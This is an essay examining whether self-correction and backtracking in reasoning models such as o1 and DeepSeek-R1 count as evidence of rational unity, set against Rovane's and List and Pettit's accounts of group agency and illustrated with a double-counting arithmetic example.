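# Self-correction and backtracking in reasoning models as evidence of rational unity

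## How reasoning models revise their own steps

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, made these models well known. While working on a problem, they often write "Wait", go back to an earlier step and replace it. People do something that looks similar when they catch themselves in a contradiction, and some philosophers consider this activity very important. Carol Rovane treats a commitment to overall consistency as the mark of a single agent, as do Christian List and Philip Pettit in a different form. It is far from clear whether a model's "Wait" is evidence of such a commitment or just a phrase that training has made frequent.

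### Tokens, traces and the reward for a right answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network runs once over all the text so far, in what is called a forward pass, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The reasoning the model writes this way before its final answer is called the trace, or chain of thought.

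In this procedure, the model can revise a step only by adding text. The wrong step stays where it was, and every later forward pass processes both the mistake and its correction.

Language models could already reason step by step when prompted, but OpenAI trained o1 to do so with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and an update makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can grade the attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, OpenAI reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning during use. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the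 problems on average and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. OpenAI also wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try another approach when the current one fails, but did not detail what the training rewarded.

DeepSeek published far more about its training method. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a long study of R1's traces, describes how the company trained R1's forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a base model that had only learned to predict text and applied reinforcement learning directly, skipping the usual stage of imitating worked examples. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Neither part rewarded the model for checking a step or keeping its steps consistent. Even so, the average response grew longer as training went on, and performance rose with it. Presumably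 a longer trace gives room for a second attempt within a single answer, and the reward reinforces whatever comes before a correct result. How much of the checking came from the reward, and how much the base model already had, is a question for the training studies.

### The "aha moment"

One passage from that training run became famous. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", calls this an aha moment, and goes back over the problem step by step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that presented both models, describes the passage as an aha moment for the researchers too. It also calls it a display of the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning, since they had supplied an incentive but no method, and the model had learned to rethink without being shown how. The paper reports that the word "wait" suddenly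 became more frequent at one point in training, and its abstract lists self-reflection and verification among the patterns that emerged.

The passage establishes that rewarding a model for right answers can lead it to write text like this. It is much weaker evidence that the rethinking contributed to the answer, because it is a single trace, and counting how often a word appears doesn't show what followed it.

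d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turned the anecdote into something testable. They saved copies of a model at intervals during training and laid down when a given copy has an "Aha!" moment on a given problem. All the earlier copies must mostly have failed the problem. Those copies must also rarely have switched strategy in the middle of it. And in the current copy, the share of correct answers among traces that contain a switch must exceed the share among all its traces by a fixed margin. Every condition concerns a rate over many samples, so no single trace can meet the definition, however striking it reads. Hardly any cases in their own runs met it, and they concluded that mid-trace shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". Their models were tiny next to DeepSeek's, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so this doesn't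 refute the original anecdote. It does show that the phrase can turn up without the benefit.

### One small problem, three continuations

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A model has to find how many of the integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It counts 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, adds them to get 70, and infers that 30 are left over. The sum is wrong because the ten multiples of 10 belong to both groups. The right figures are 60 and 40. At this point the model writes "Wait", and the trace could go on in any of these ways:

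- (a) The model writes that it has counted the ten multiples of 10 twice. It corrects 70 to 60, and then also corrects 30 to 40.
- (b) It gives the same explanation and corrects 70 to 60, but leaves 30 standing as the answer.
- (c) It announces a check, repeats that 50 + 20 = 70, and keeps 30.

"Revision" can refer to any point where a reasoning trace rechecks, withdraws or replaces an earlier step. These three need to be distinguished when weighing the evidence, but a search for the word "Wait" would count them all the same way.

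Some revisions only confirm earlier work, and continuation (c) confirms something false. Others, including (a) and (b), correct a slip, such as a wrong figure or a lost minus sign, but keep the method. A larger revision changes the method. For example, the model might drop the addition and reason that a number divisible by neither 2 nor 5 must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which makes four in every ten and so 40 in all. Backtracking is the usual term for abandoning a step or an approach in this way and resuming from a point before it.

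A changed answer is the easiest kind of revision to measure. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to find every answer proposal in a trace, meaning every line that states a candidate answer and where the model could have stopped. They then compared each proposal with the next. The answer can go from right to right, from wrong to the same wrong answer, from wrong to right, from wrong to a different wrong answer, or from right to wrong. They call the first two confirmatory, because the answer doesn't change, and the move from wrong to right corrective.

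This scheme gives some odd results in the example. Continuation (a) is labeled corrective, as one would hope. But if the model restates its answer at the end, (b) and (c) are both labeled confirmatory, although (b) found and repaired a real error. The switch to counting last digits is labeled corrective even if the model never withdraws the 70, which would leave the trace with 70 numbers out of a hundred that are divisible by 2 or 5 and 40 that are not. So the labels work well for studying whether revision improves answers, but less well for studying consistency, and they don't cover anything a model fixes before it first proposes an answer.

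In the last kind, the model corrects itself without saying so. It writes 70, and a few lines later it uses 60 instead, subtracting it from 100. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark reconsideration in R1's traces, and many studies search for words like these. Such searches count (c) but miss silent repairs, which may involve more actual correction.

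### Three readings

Such revisions may be signs of a commitment to consistency. On this view, the model corrects 70 as part of keeping its steps consistent as one body of reasoning, and it must drop 30 because 30 no longer fits with the rest.

A more modest reading is that the network contains a local mechanism that detects when a nearby step is probably wrong and makes a replacement likely. This would be useful, but it could still leave the reasoning as a whole inconsistent, just as a spelling checker can fix every word on a page without removing contradictions between sentences. The most deflationary reading is that "Wait" is a habit of style. Training has made the word probable at certain points in a trace, and its appearance is largely unrelated to whether the model then checks anything.

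Continuations (a), (b) and (c) can't simply be matched to the three readings in that order. Continuation (a) might come from a local mechanism that happened to operate twice, or 100 − 60 = 40 may just be the most likely next line once the text contains "60 numbers". Continuation (b) might be a lapse by a thinker that does hold itself to consistency, and Rovane's criterion explicitly allows for such lapses. People also recheck a sum and make the same mistake again, as in (c).

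One trace therefore does little to show which reading is right. A pattern over many traces could separate the readings, and an intervention could do so better. An experimenter can plant an error and watch what follows, delete the check and see whether the final answer gets worse, or put the 30 several pages away from the 70 it depends on. The right reading may also differ from one model to another, or even between two revisions in the same trace.

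### Which traces outsiders can read

All of this requires reasoning traces, which outsiders mostly can't get for the leading commercial models. OpenAI set the pattern with o1 by hiding the chain of thought and showing users a summary written by a model. In its launch post, OpenAI argued that a hidden chain of thought would let it monitor the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". It said the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered for this to work, so the trace couldn't be trained to comply with policy or please users. OpenAI didn't want to show users an unaligned trace, and it also cited competitive advantage.

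OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still withhold their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens but provides a summary on request, according to its November 2026 developer guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, from the same month, no setting returns the raw chain of thought from Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. A different model writes the summaries, and the newer Claude models return an empty field instead of a summary by default. Requests for the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer may be refused. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface that outputs only summaries for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series.

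The Chinese developers are more open. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, and the Chinese edition of November 2026, *思考模式*, keeps that field. Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* describes the same field for the Kimi models but states only that Kimi K3 "may" return it. In newer instructions that also cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI tells developers to send the model's messages back with the reasoning included. OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. A participant in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, notes that gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning, and Kang and colleagues were able to include its traces in their study.

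A summary is a poor substitute for the raw trace when studying self-correction. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, and a good summariser would leave out a false start that led nowhere. Counting the "Waits" in a summary would therefore measure the summariser's behaviour rather than the reasoning model's. Experiments require more than a readable trace. A researcher needs control over the raw text to plant an error and have the model continue from it, and needs the weights to examine the network's internal activations. An interface that only returns the trace does not provide the weights.

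That is why most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, chiefly DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on its traces, and Alibaba's Qwen family. Many of these models date from 2025. Anthropic describes Claude as checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail, so it is a fair guess that closed models revise in broadly similar ways. But we can't tell from a developer's description whether a model that corrects its 70 goes on to correct its 30.

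Even a raw trace is text that the model produced, and it may not reflect the computation that led to the answer. OpenAI's "assuming" acknowledges this difficulty. For example, a model could write all of (a) even if it already had 40 available before it wrote "Wait".

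## What Rovane, List and Pettit require of a unified agent

Correcting a wrong figure is evidence of a unified agent only if being unified is connected to making such corrections. Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, has described in detail what a unified agent is, as have Christian List and Philip Pettit in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Their examples are mostly groups of people, such as committees, companies and university departments. These examples are useful here because a committee has no brain that could explain its unity, so anyone who claims that it thinks as one has to say what its unity consists in.

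Consistency is central to both accounts, but Rovane requires a thinker to hold itself to that standard, while List and Pettit require a system to meet it reliably. A thinker that keeps failing and keeps trying to correct its failures may therefore satisfy Rovane's requirement but not List and Pettit's.

### Judging in the light of everything one thinks

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, starts from an agent that faces several options and wants to know which is best. "Best" means best from the agent's own point of view, given everything it thinks, so the agent need not be omniscient. Rovane calls the answer an all-things-considered judgment, and the thoughts that ought to go into it make up the agent's deliberative point of view.

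In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, Rovane (2017) explains that rationality doesn't require people to weigh matters on which they have no view. Nor does it require them to weigh other people's opinions, unless something they already think gives them a reason to. Ignoring a neighbour's wishes may be a moral failing without being irrational. But rationality does require people to weigh all of their own views that bear on a choice, including inconvenient ones.

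Rovane doesn't offer a full list of what this ideal demands, but she says any list would have to include three activities:

- resolving conflicts, by getting rid of contradictory beliefs and by ranking and weighing the things one values;
- identifying the options, given what one believes about one's abilities and circumstances;
- working out what one's thoughts imply when taken together, in order to reach an answer.

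Suppose a woman in Leeds is deciding whether to take a job in Lisbon. She believes rents there are low because a friend told her so years ago, but she also believes they have doubled since, so she has to give up the first belief. She has to weigh the salary against living near her father. Her options may include asking to start in the autumn. Then she notices that the salary covers the rent only if she stops flying home every month, and that she had been counting on those flights when she told herself the move wouldn't affect her father much. She has to consider the rent, the flights and her father together to see that the move would affect him more than she had assumed.

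Rovane also states the ideal as a set of requirements. Consistency requires resolving conflicts among one's beliefs, closure requires accepting what one's attitudes imply, and transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Consistency is only part of the ideal because a person could remove every contradiction they noticed without working out what their remaining beliefs imply, just as a model can correct 70 to 60 without changing the 30 that depended on the 70.

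### Falling short of the ideal

People often act without deliberating, and Rovane grants that when they do deliberate, they usually fall short of an all-things-considered judgment. Her criterion for an agent is therefore commitment to reaching such judgments, since requiring success would leave very few agents. A committed agent believes it ought to do whatever would come out best if it took proper account of everything it thinks.

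Rovane contrasts a commitment with a causal disposition, such as sugar's disposition to dissolve in water. If a white lump didn't dissolve after an hour in warm water, we would conclude that it wasn't sugar, and we wouldn't fault it for failing to dissolve. But Rovane says that someone who fails to live up to a commitment still has it, as long as they think they ought to live up to it and take their failures as occasions for self-criticism. A lapse on its own is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks a commitment, and their response to the lapse is more informative.

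Rovane holds that the self-criticism has to draw on the person's whole outlook, and she gives an example from her own life. She never feels any desire to attend political rallies, but she has sometimes wished that she had the desire and that it would move her to go. Harry Frankfurt calls such a wish a second-order volition. Although it looks like a standard by which she could judge herself for staying at home, she should criticise the wish itself, because her other thoughts together imply that she ought not to go. She thinks that rallies are only one of many worthwhile political activities, that she has an aversion to crowds, and that, other things being equal, it is better to choose worthwhile activities one doesn't have an aversion to.

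So a unified agent needs more than one part of its mind supervising another. In the rally case, the supervising wish turns out to be the mistake, and the agent can discover this only because that wish is open to review along with everything else. A checker that compared each thought with a fixed standard, but was never itself reviewed against the other thoughts, would lack the commitment Rovane describes even if it caught many errors.

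Commitment also explains why it makes sense to hold someone responsible. We can ask a committed agent why it did what it did, even when it acted against its own better judgment, because it accepts a standard that its reasons may have failed to meet. Rovane thinks such an agent should be open to the same criticism from others, though it may dispute what they say.

### The Manhattan Project and the philosophy department

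Her best-known case of a group that took on this commitment is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. General Groves, the officer in charge, wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they had to talk, because they could understand the significance of their results only by discussing them together. As Rovane tells it, he also told them to bring their findings to joint meetings and work out together what all the findings showed, rather than arrive with a conclusion and try to win the others over.

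On Rovane's reading, Oppenheimer in effect imposed the ideal of the all-things-considered judgment on the Manhattan Project as a whole. The scientists then deliberated from a point of view that belonged to none of them separately. Some didn't know what the other teams had found, and some disagreed with parts of it. A single scientist could in principle have thought all of the project's thoughts, but in practice nobody was in a position to.

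Rovane doesn't examine how closely the real meetings followed Oppenheimer's instruction, and her argument doesn't depend on it. She says that it requires only that group agents be possible, and that her claim would stand even if none had ever existed, though she thinks some real groups may qualify.

The other case is the Columbia philosophy department's review of its Ph.D. requirements. Some of the staff wanted nothing beyond the dissertation, while others wanted one or two foreign languages, a serious logic requirement, history, or various examinations. Voting on each item separately might well have produced an incoherent set of requirements, because people who vote the same way on one item often do so for different reasons, and those reasons will lead them to vote differently on the next. Voting on complete packages, each of them coherent, would avoid this. But the director of graduate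 studies would still have no good answer when a student asked why the language exam was compulsory. The director could only reply that most people had voted for it, for various reasons.

Rovane recommends that the department's members pool their considerations and work out what follows from all of them together. The language requirement shows how hard this can be. Its original purpose was to open up work in foreign languages generally, so that students wouldn't have to confine themselves to research in English. But a certificate does little good unless the standard is high, and reaching a high standard takes time away from philosophy. The department can therefore ask for fewer languages as it raises the standard, and settling on only one undermines the original purpose. If the department concludes that a language exam is pointless without a high standard, it also has to ask whether the same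 is true of logic, and if not, why not.

Consistency here means consistency among reasons. A department could require both French and elementary logic without contradicting itself, yet have defended the French exam with an argument that counts against the logic exam. Someone who read only the list of requirements would not see the problem.

Pooling considerations doesn't depend on agreement. Rovane opposed all the standard requirements except the dissertation. If she had been the department's dictator, she would have set most of these considerations aside, but in the department's deliberation she had to help weigh them.

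### Projects, effort and will

Rovane thinks people hold one particular set of thoughts together in this way because a project gives them a reason to. She thinks human beings start life as wantons, Frankfurt's word for creatures that act on the desire of the moment without caring which desires move them. Someone who wants to become a dancer, or to save up for a large purchase, can't live like that. They have to ask whether the present impulse fits the project and what the next step is, given the steps already taken. The resulting point of view doesn't last long at first, but careers and families can extend it over most of a life, and a shared project can extend it over several people.

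This leads to her most unusual thesis, that an agent is always a product of effort and will. Humans are born with a body, a brain and a capacity to deliberate, but in her view an agent comes into existence only when deliberation brings various thoughts together as things to take into account jointly. A group may therefore be an agent, and one human life may contain several agents. The possibility of several agents in one life matters later in this report, for models whose traces read like several voices.

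Rovane's claim that an agent comes about through effort sounds paradoxical, since it seems that somebody must already be there to make the effort. She replies that an agent consists only of thoughts and actions that stand in the right relations. On her view, the commitment to unity is a feature of those thoughts, which treat one another as bearing on a common project. She argues that adding a soul or a self to hold the commitment wouldn't help, because the soul would need thoughts with exactly that content to hold it. The reply is clever, but it describes thoughts as recognising and responding to one another, which is how one would normally describe agents.

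Rovane clearly excludes unity that comes about automatically. Her example is surgery that cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Patients soon move about normally again. The philosopher Thomas Nagel noted that even when experiments feed different information to the two halves, they try to coordinate as well as they can. Rovane points out that this effort happens without any thought about whether it is worth making, and that animals incapable of deliberation also coordinate their movements, so being well organised is not the same as being committed to rational unity.

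### What List and Pettit ask of a system

List and Pettit begin with the sort of system that Rovane sets aside. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023), a later statement of the approach, compares a sunflower with a simple robot. The sunflower reliably turns toward the sun, but it copes with so little variation that it would be odd to call it an agent. The robot's one goal is to stand fallen objects upright on a table. It scans the table, detects that a bottle is on its side, and adjusts its grip and path to the bottle's size, shape and distance. Pettit holds that this is enough to make the robot a simple agent.

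The robot has to meet three kinds of standard. Its attitudes must fit the evidence, so it should represent the bottle as fallen when its sensors indicate that it has fallen. Its attitudes must also fit one another, so it shouldn't represent the same bottle as both fallen and upright. And its actions must fit its attitudes, so given its goal and its representation of the bottle, it should move to pick the bottle up. Pettit allows that poor lighting may mislead the robot, or that it may knock a glass off the table, as long as it is reliable in normal circumstances.

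A unified agent has to act well reliably, not merely by luck. Several strangers on a beach might see a child in trouble in the water and form a human chain to reach it. They act together and act well, but Pettit argues that nothing in the way the group is organised settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change, and those procedures continue when its personnel change. Pettit describes the attitudes and habits of inference that such a body needs as an "interconnected, relatively holistic web".

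A group must meet the standards robustly, so a committee whose decisions for the year happen to be consistent doesn't qualify if one member's change of mind could easily have made those decisions contradictory.

These conditions don't require the robot to care about consistency, or even to have a concept of it. The robot isn't a counterexample to Rovane, though, because she restricts her account to what she calls reflective rational agency, in which an agent deliberates from a point of view. So far, Rovane is partly describing something different from what List and Pettit describe. Their accounts become more similar when List and Pettit turn to groups of people, because it is surprisingly difficult to design a group that is consistent.

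### Three consistent members and an inconsistent group

Suppose three members of a hiring panel vote on whether a candidate can teach (p), has a good research record (q) and is free to start in September (r). They also vote on whether the candidate meets all three requirements (p and q and r).

| | p | q | r | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | no |
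| Member C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each member has consistent opinions, because each rejects one requirement and therefore rejects the combination. But the panel accepts each of p, q and r by two votes to one and unanimously rejects their conjunction. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Rovane recounts it as a case of judges who accept two premises by majority but fail to accept the conclusion that the premises entail.

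In 2002 List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem as majority voting. No rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments if it accepts any consistent opinions the members might have, gives every member equal weight, and settles each proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

Under those conditions, only the number of yes votes can matter. In a group of three, suppose first that two yes votes are enough to accept a proposition. The panel in the table then accepts p, q and r, so it must also accept their conjunction, which has no votes. Zero votes must therefore be enough too. But then three votes can't be enough, because the negation of a unanimously accepted proposition has zero votes, and the group would have to accept both. Now let A and B accept everything while C rejects p, and with it the conjunction. The group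 accepts the conjunction, which has two votes, but rejects q, one of its conjuncts, which has three.

Suppose instead that two yes votes are not enough. The group has to take a side, so when a proposition gets two votes in favour, the group must accept its negation, which has only one. One vote is then enough for any proposition. Let A accept everything, B accept only q, and C accept nothing. The conjunction passes with one vote while q fails with two, so the group has contradicted itself again.

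A group can avoid inconsistency by giving up one of the conditions. A dictator would keep the group's judgments consistent, but the members' views would no longer have equal weight. The group could also vote only on p, q and r and derive the conjunction from the results, which means treating some propositions differently from others. This works if the group knows beforehand which questions are the premises, but many groups face their questions one at a time over years.

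### The straw-vote procedure

Pettit's proposal for such a group is the straw-vote procedure. It keeps the vote but makes the result provisional until the group has compared it with what it already holds:

1. The members vote on a new issue.
2. They check the result against the record of judgments that the group has already accepted.
3. If the result is consistent with the record, they add it.
4. If it isn't, they identify the judgments that can't all stand, including the new one, and discuss which to give up.
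5. They decide which judgment to revise, by a further vote if necessary, and the corrected set becomes the record for the next issue.

Suppose the hiring panel takes its questions in the order of the table. It accepts p, q and r without conflict. Then the members unanimously reject the conjunction, and the check finds a conflict. They could decide that the candidate meets all the requirements after all, or reconsider their judgment on the teaching, the research or the starting date. If someone has just learned that the candidate has a contract elsewhere until January, the natural course is to withdraw r and keep the rejection.

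The check has to cover the record as a whole. Any three of the panel's four judgments are consistent, but all four together are not, so the members would find nothing wrong if they compared the new judgment with the old ones singly or in pairs. The check gets harder as the record grows, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of judgments.

A simpler rule would always let earlier judgments stand. After accepting p, q and r, the panel would have to accept the conjunction, whatever its members thought of it. This guarantees consistency and saves discussion, but it makes the outcome depend on the order of the questions, even when the members' opinions stay the same. If the panel votes on p, then q, then r, it must find the candidate qualified. If it votes on the conjunction before r, everyone votes no, and the panel must then conclude that the candidate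 isn't free in September, even though two of the three members think otherwise.

The rule also prevents the panel from revising old judgments in light of new evidence. If the news about the contract arrives after the panel has accepted r, the panel can't use it. Its attitudes then fit one another but no longer fit the evidence, and List and Pettit require both. If the rule instead always favoured the newest judgment, one careless vote could overturn earlier judgments that the group had good reason to keep. The members need to be free to revise either the old judgment or the new one, so that they can ask which is wrong.

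### Being rational and reasoning

The procedure requires the members to reason, which the table-top robot never does. Pettit distinguishes reasoning from rationality in his 2007 paper *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency*. A system is rational to the extent that its attitudes and actions meet the standards, and its design may be enough to ensure that. Some agents also reason, which they do intentionally to become more rational than their design alone would make them.

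A dog that waits at the back door and then hears its owner at the front will run to the front. It has rationally updated a belief, and it can do this without any beliefs about its own beliefs or about the propositions that the owner is at the back and that the owner is at the front. A person can also form beliefs about propositions. She may notice, for example, that "Anna left at noon" is inconsistent with "I spoke to Anna in the office at one". Pettit calls this kind of belief a meta-propositional attitude. Language makes such beliefs much easier to form, since a sentence expresses a proposition in a form that one can examine and compare with others.

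Once she has noticed the inconsistency, she might give up one of the two beliefs or ask a colleague when Anna left. The higher-level belief gives her feedback on her existing commitments, which can lead her to change them. Both the feedback and its influence on her commitments are necessary. If she noticed the contradiction and carried on believing both sentences without any discomfort, her reasoning would not have made her any more rational.

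A group doesn't get the feedback automatically. Every member of the hiring panel has consistent opinions, so a member who looks only at their own views will find nothing to correct. The panel needs a record of its joint decisions, and its members have to care whether that record is consistent. Without both, the panel might go on contradicting itself.

Pettit distinguishes self-organising systems from self-governing ones. His example of self-organisation is a flock of birds in which each bird moves toward any food it detects and stays within a certain distance of its neighbours. The flock forages as if it had a single purpose. This order results from the birds responding to one another, and neither the birds nor the flock need any belief about how the whole should behave. A self-governing system forms judgments about its own attitudes and changes them because they fail to meet a standard.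 The theorem about voting explains why Pettit thinks groups of people generally have to govern themselves. If every simple rule for combining their opinions can produce contradictions, somebody has to look out for the contradictions and deal with them.

Pettit adds that people, unlike birds in a flock, must intentionally go along with a group agent's procedures to be part of it. They may do so unwillingly, as when someone takes a job with a company only because the alternative is hunger. But even then, they know that they are playing a part in what the company does.

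Pettit's example of a failure of self-government is the editorial committee of an academic journal. In January its three members vote to promise subscribers that the price won't rise for five years. Midyear they vote to send every submission to outside reviewers and abide by their verdicts. In December they have to decide whether to treat technical papers, which are expensive to produce, the same as other papers. If they do, the reviewers may accept so many technical papers that the committee has to raise the price or overrule the reviewers. Even so, each of the three policies may have majority support, just as p, q and r each did.

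Suppose the editors see the problem and agree that the committee has to give something up. But when they vote again, each still supports the policies they personally favour, so the majority for technical papers survives. The committee has acted against its own judgment about what it ought to do, like a person who sincerely agrees to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette. Pettit regards this as weakness of will in a group, and a group can be weak-willed and still be an agent.

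That is close to Rovane's view that commitment matters more than success, but List and Pettit also require robustness. If the editors behaved like this every month, the committee would no longer reliably meet the standards, and on List and Pettit's conditions it would be doubtful whether it was an agent, however much it regretted its record. Rovane doesn't set a comparable minimum rate of success, but she does require effort. She speaks of a department that "follows through on deliberating" from its pooled considerations. A committee that said it was committed to consistency but never tried to achieve it wouldn't satisfy her either.

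### Whether an improved vote is deliberation

Rovane finds it peculiar that List and Pettit try to repair methods of combining individual opinions after showing that these methods fail to make a group rational. The repairs she has in mind include straw polls that track how the votes are developing, clearer statements of how the issues are logically related, and careful choice of the order of votes. She thinks it would be better to ask how individual agents manage to be rational, and whether a group could do the same.

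Rovane's main objection is that people don't share reasons by voting. She concedes that attaching a written rationale to each package of Ph.D. requirements might work, since people would then be voting for reasons as well as results. But if the department intends to be bound by the rationale, it must apply it again when related questions come up in later years. A method that responds to reasons in this way is already deliberation, and counting votes no longer explains the outcome. In the later article, Rovane turns this into a dilemma. If the social process doesn't conform to the requirements of individual rationality, it won't produce a single agent. If it does conform, we may doubt that it is still a social process among several agents, because it looks like the deliberation of one.

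This criticism applies only partly to the straw-vote procedure. When the hiring panel finds a conflict, its members discuss the panel's judgments as a set and look for the one they should give up, rather than just counting opinions again. This is much closer to what Oppenheimer wanted than to an ordinary ballot.

The panel doesn't entirely escape the difficulty that Rovane's director of graduate studies faced. Suppose that two members vote to withdraw r, one because of the candidate's contract and the other because the candidate lives three hours away. The record now states that the candidate isn't free in September, and it is consistent. The next candidate has no contract elsewhere but also lives three hours away. The panel can accept or reject this candidate's availability without contradicting the record, and it has no policy on distance to report if the student newspaper asks for one.

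The panel could respond by voting on its reasons too and adding them to the record. Later votes would then also have to be consistent with the judgment "Living three hours away doesn't make a candidate unavailable." If the panel did this regularly, the two methods would differ only slightly, in when the reasoning happens. In the straw-vote procedure, the members reason together when a vote produces a conflict. Rovane's department works out the joint implications of its considerations before it reaches a verdict, whether or not there is a conflict.

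*Group Agency* came out three years before Rovane's criticism, but List and Pettit's position suggests a reply. They are functionalists about the mind, which means that they identify mental states by what those states do rather than by what they are made of or where they came from. On this view, a group that robustly forms sensible judgments and acts on them is an agent, even if the process began with a vote. Pettit's 2007 paper also gives them a reason to reject the charge that they merely improve on voting. He agrees with Rovane that combining opinions isn't enough, and he concludes that groups have to reason about their own judgments. In his later account, a group agent also needs a voice that can speak for it and a capacity to make and honour commitments.

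Rovane disagrees more sharply with List and Pettit about what happens to a group's members. List and Pettit hold that each human being is a natural person and remains a single agent while taking part in a group. They dismiss the idea that one person might contain several autonomous voices as "little short of comic". Rovane replies that any laughter is nervous, because their own arguments should have led them to the same conclusion. If a group's members have to create its unity, she sees no reason why an individual's unity should come with the body. Neither remark about comedy is much of an argument, but her underlying point is serious, and List and Pettit's conditions for agency don't by themselves explain why human beings should be an exception.

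List and Pettit, as functionalists, can also object to Rovane. She insists that commitments aren't dispositions, yet she says that an agent keeps a commitment as long as it is prepared to criticise its own failures. Being prepared to do something sounds much like being disposed to do it. Rovane replies that a description of what an agent tends to do leaves out that some of what it does is a failure by its own standards. Even a complete account of when an agent criticises itself wouldn't show that the criticism was right. She admits that this may not convince everyone, and asks only that a functionalist account adequately capture the same phenomena, including the sense that one ought to have done better.

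The two accounts differ on some cases even if that dispute is left unresolved. A department might hand its records to a computer program that, whenever two decisions conflict, withdraws the one with less evidence, while the staff carry out the rest without thinking about how it fits together. The department's judgments stay consistent and well supported from year to year, so it does well by List and Pettit's basic standards, although it hardly reasons in Pettit's sense. It lacks what Rovane considers essential, because nobody and nothing in it is trying to judge in light of everything the department thinks. A second department has no such program and constantly contradicts itself, but each time someone points out a contradiction, its members accept the error, return to their reasons and try to work out what else has to change. Rovane could count the second department as a single agent, while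 List and Pettit would want to know how often these attempts succeed.

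## What would make a revision evidence of commitment

Rovane, List and Pettit wrote about committees and about people making decisions, so their requirements have to be turned into things one could look for in a reasoning trace. Six tests cover most of them:

1. A conflict between steps triggers the revision.
2. Either side of the conflict can be given up, depending on the evidence.
3. The correction reaches whatever depended on the error.
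4. All of this holds across varied cases.
5. The system treats the earlier step as its own standing commitment.
6. When someone points out a lapse, the system treats it as a failure.

None of these philosophers gives this list, but each item follows from something that at least one of them requires.

### The tests applied to a miscount

In the running example, a model counts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 twice, so it gets 70 instead of 60 and then 30 instead of 40, before writing "Wait".

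One can test whether the conflict prompted this by changing the problem so that the same kind of sum is correct. Suppose the question is how many of the numbers are neither even nor an odd multiple of 5. There are 50 even numbers and 10 odd multiples of 5, and no number belongs to both groups, so adding the two counts is correct. The two traces would look almost alike. If "Wait" follows the correct sum as often as the incorrect one, the double counting probably does not prompt it. Careful people sometimes recheck correct sums too, so the test is whether rechecking becomes more frequent when something is wrong.

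Now suppose the model also counts by last digit and gets 40, which contradicts the 30 it reached by subtraction. Here it should drop the 30. But the mistake could just as easily be in the second count. If the model had correctly subtracted 60 from 100, then missed the numbers ending in 9 when counting by last digit and got 30, it should keep the 40. A model that always trusted its newest line would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

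The model also has to correct the later steps that depend on the error. Suppose the trace goes on to say that a number drawn at random has a 3/10 chance of being divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Once 70 becomes 60, the model should change 30 to 40 and 3/10 to 2/5, and it should leave the 50 and the 20 alone because they were right. If it started again from scratch, it would end up consistent without showing that it tracks which steps depend on which. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, explain coherence in terms of support. They argue that an absence of clashes isn't enough, since random, unrelated attitudes don't clash either. In the trace, this would mean that the 40 has to be there because of the 60.

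Sometimes a thinker can't tell which step to give up. The full version of Pettit's straw-vote procedure, quoted in Szigeti's *Why Change the Subject?* (2014), covers this case. A group that can't resolve an inconsistency should try to quarantine it so that it causes no trouble elsewhere. If that fails, the group should admit defeat on the issue or perhaps disband. A model that wrote "these two counts disagree and I can't tell which is wrong, so I won't rely on either" would therefore do well, even though it had corrected nothing.

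Counting multiples of 2 and 5 is a common exercise, and a model may have seen the answer many times in training, so we would want to see the same behaviour with multiples of 6 and 9 up to 500, with a train timetable, and with a legal argument that contains no numbers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain the worry with a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations depend on particular contents, as when a model has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others apply the same procedure whatever the contents, as when someone infers q from p and "if p then q". Corrections could be of either kind. A model might have learned that a retraction tends to follow this particular 70 without learning anything about overlapping groups.

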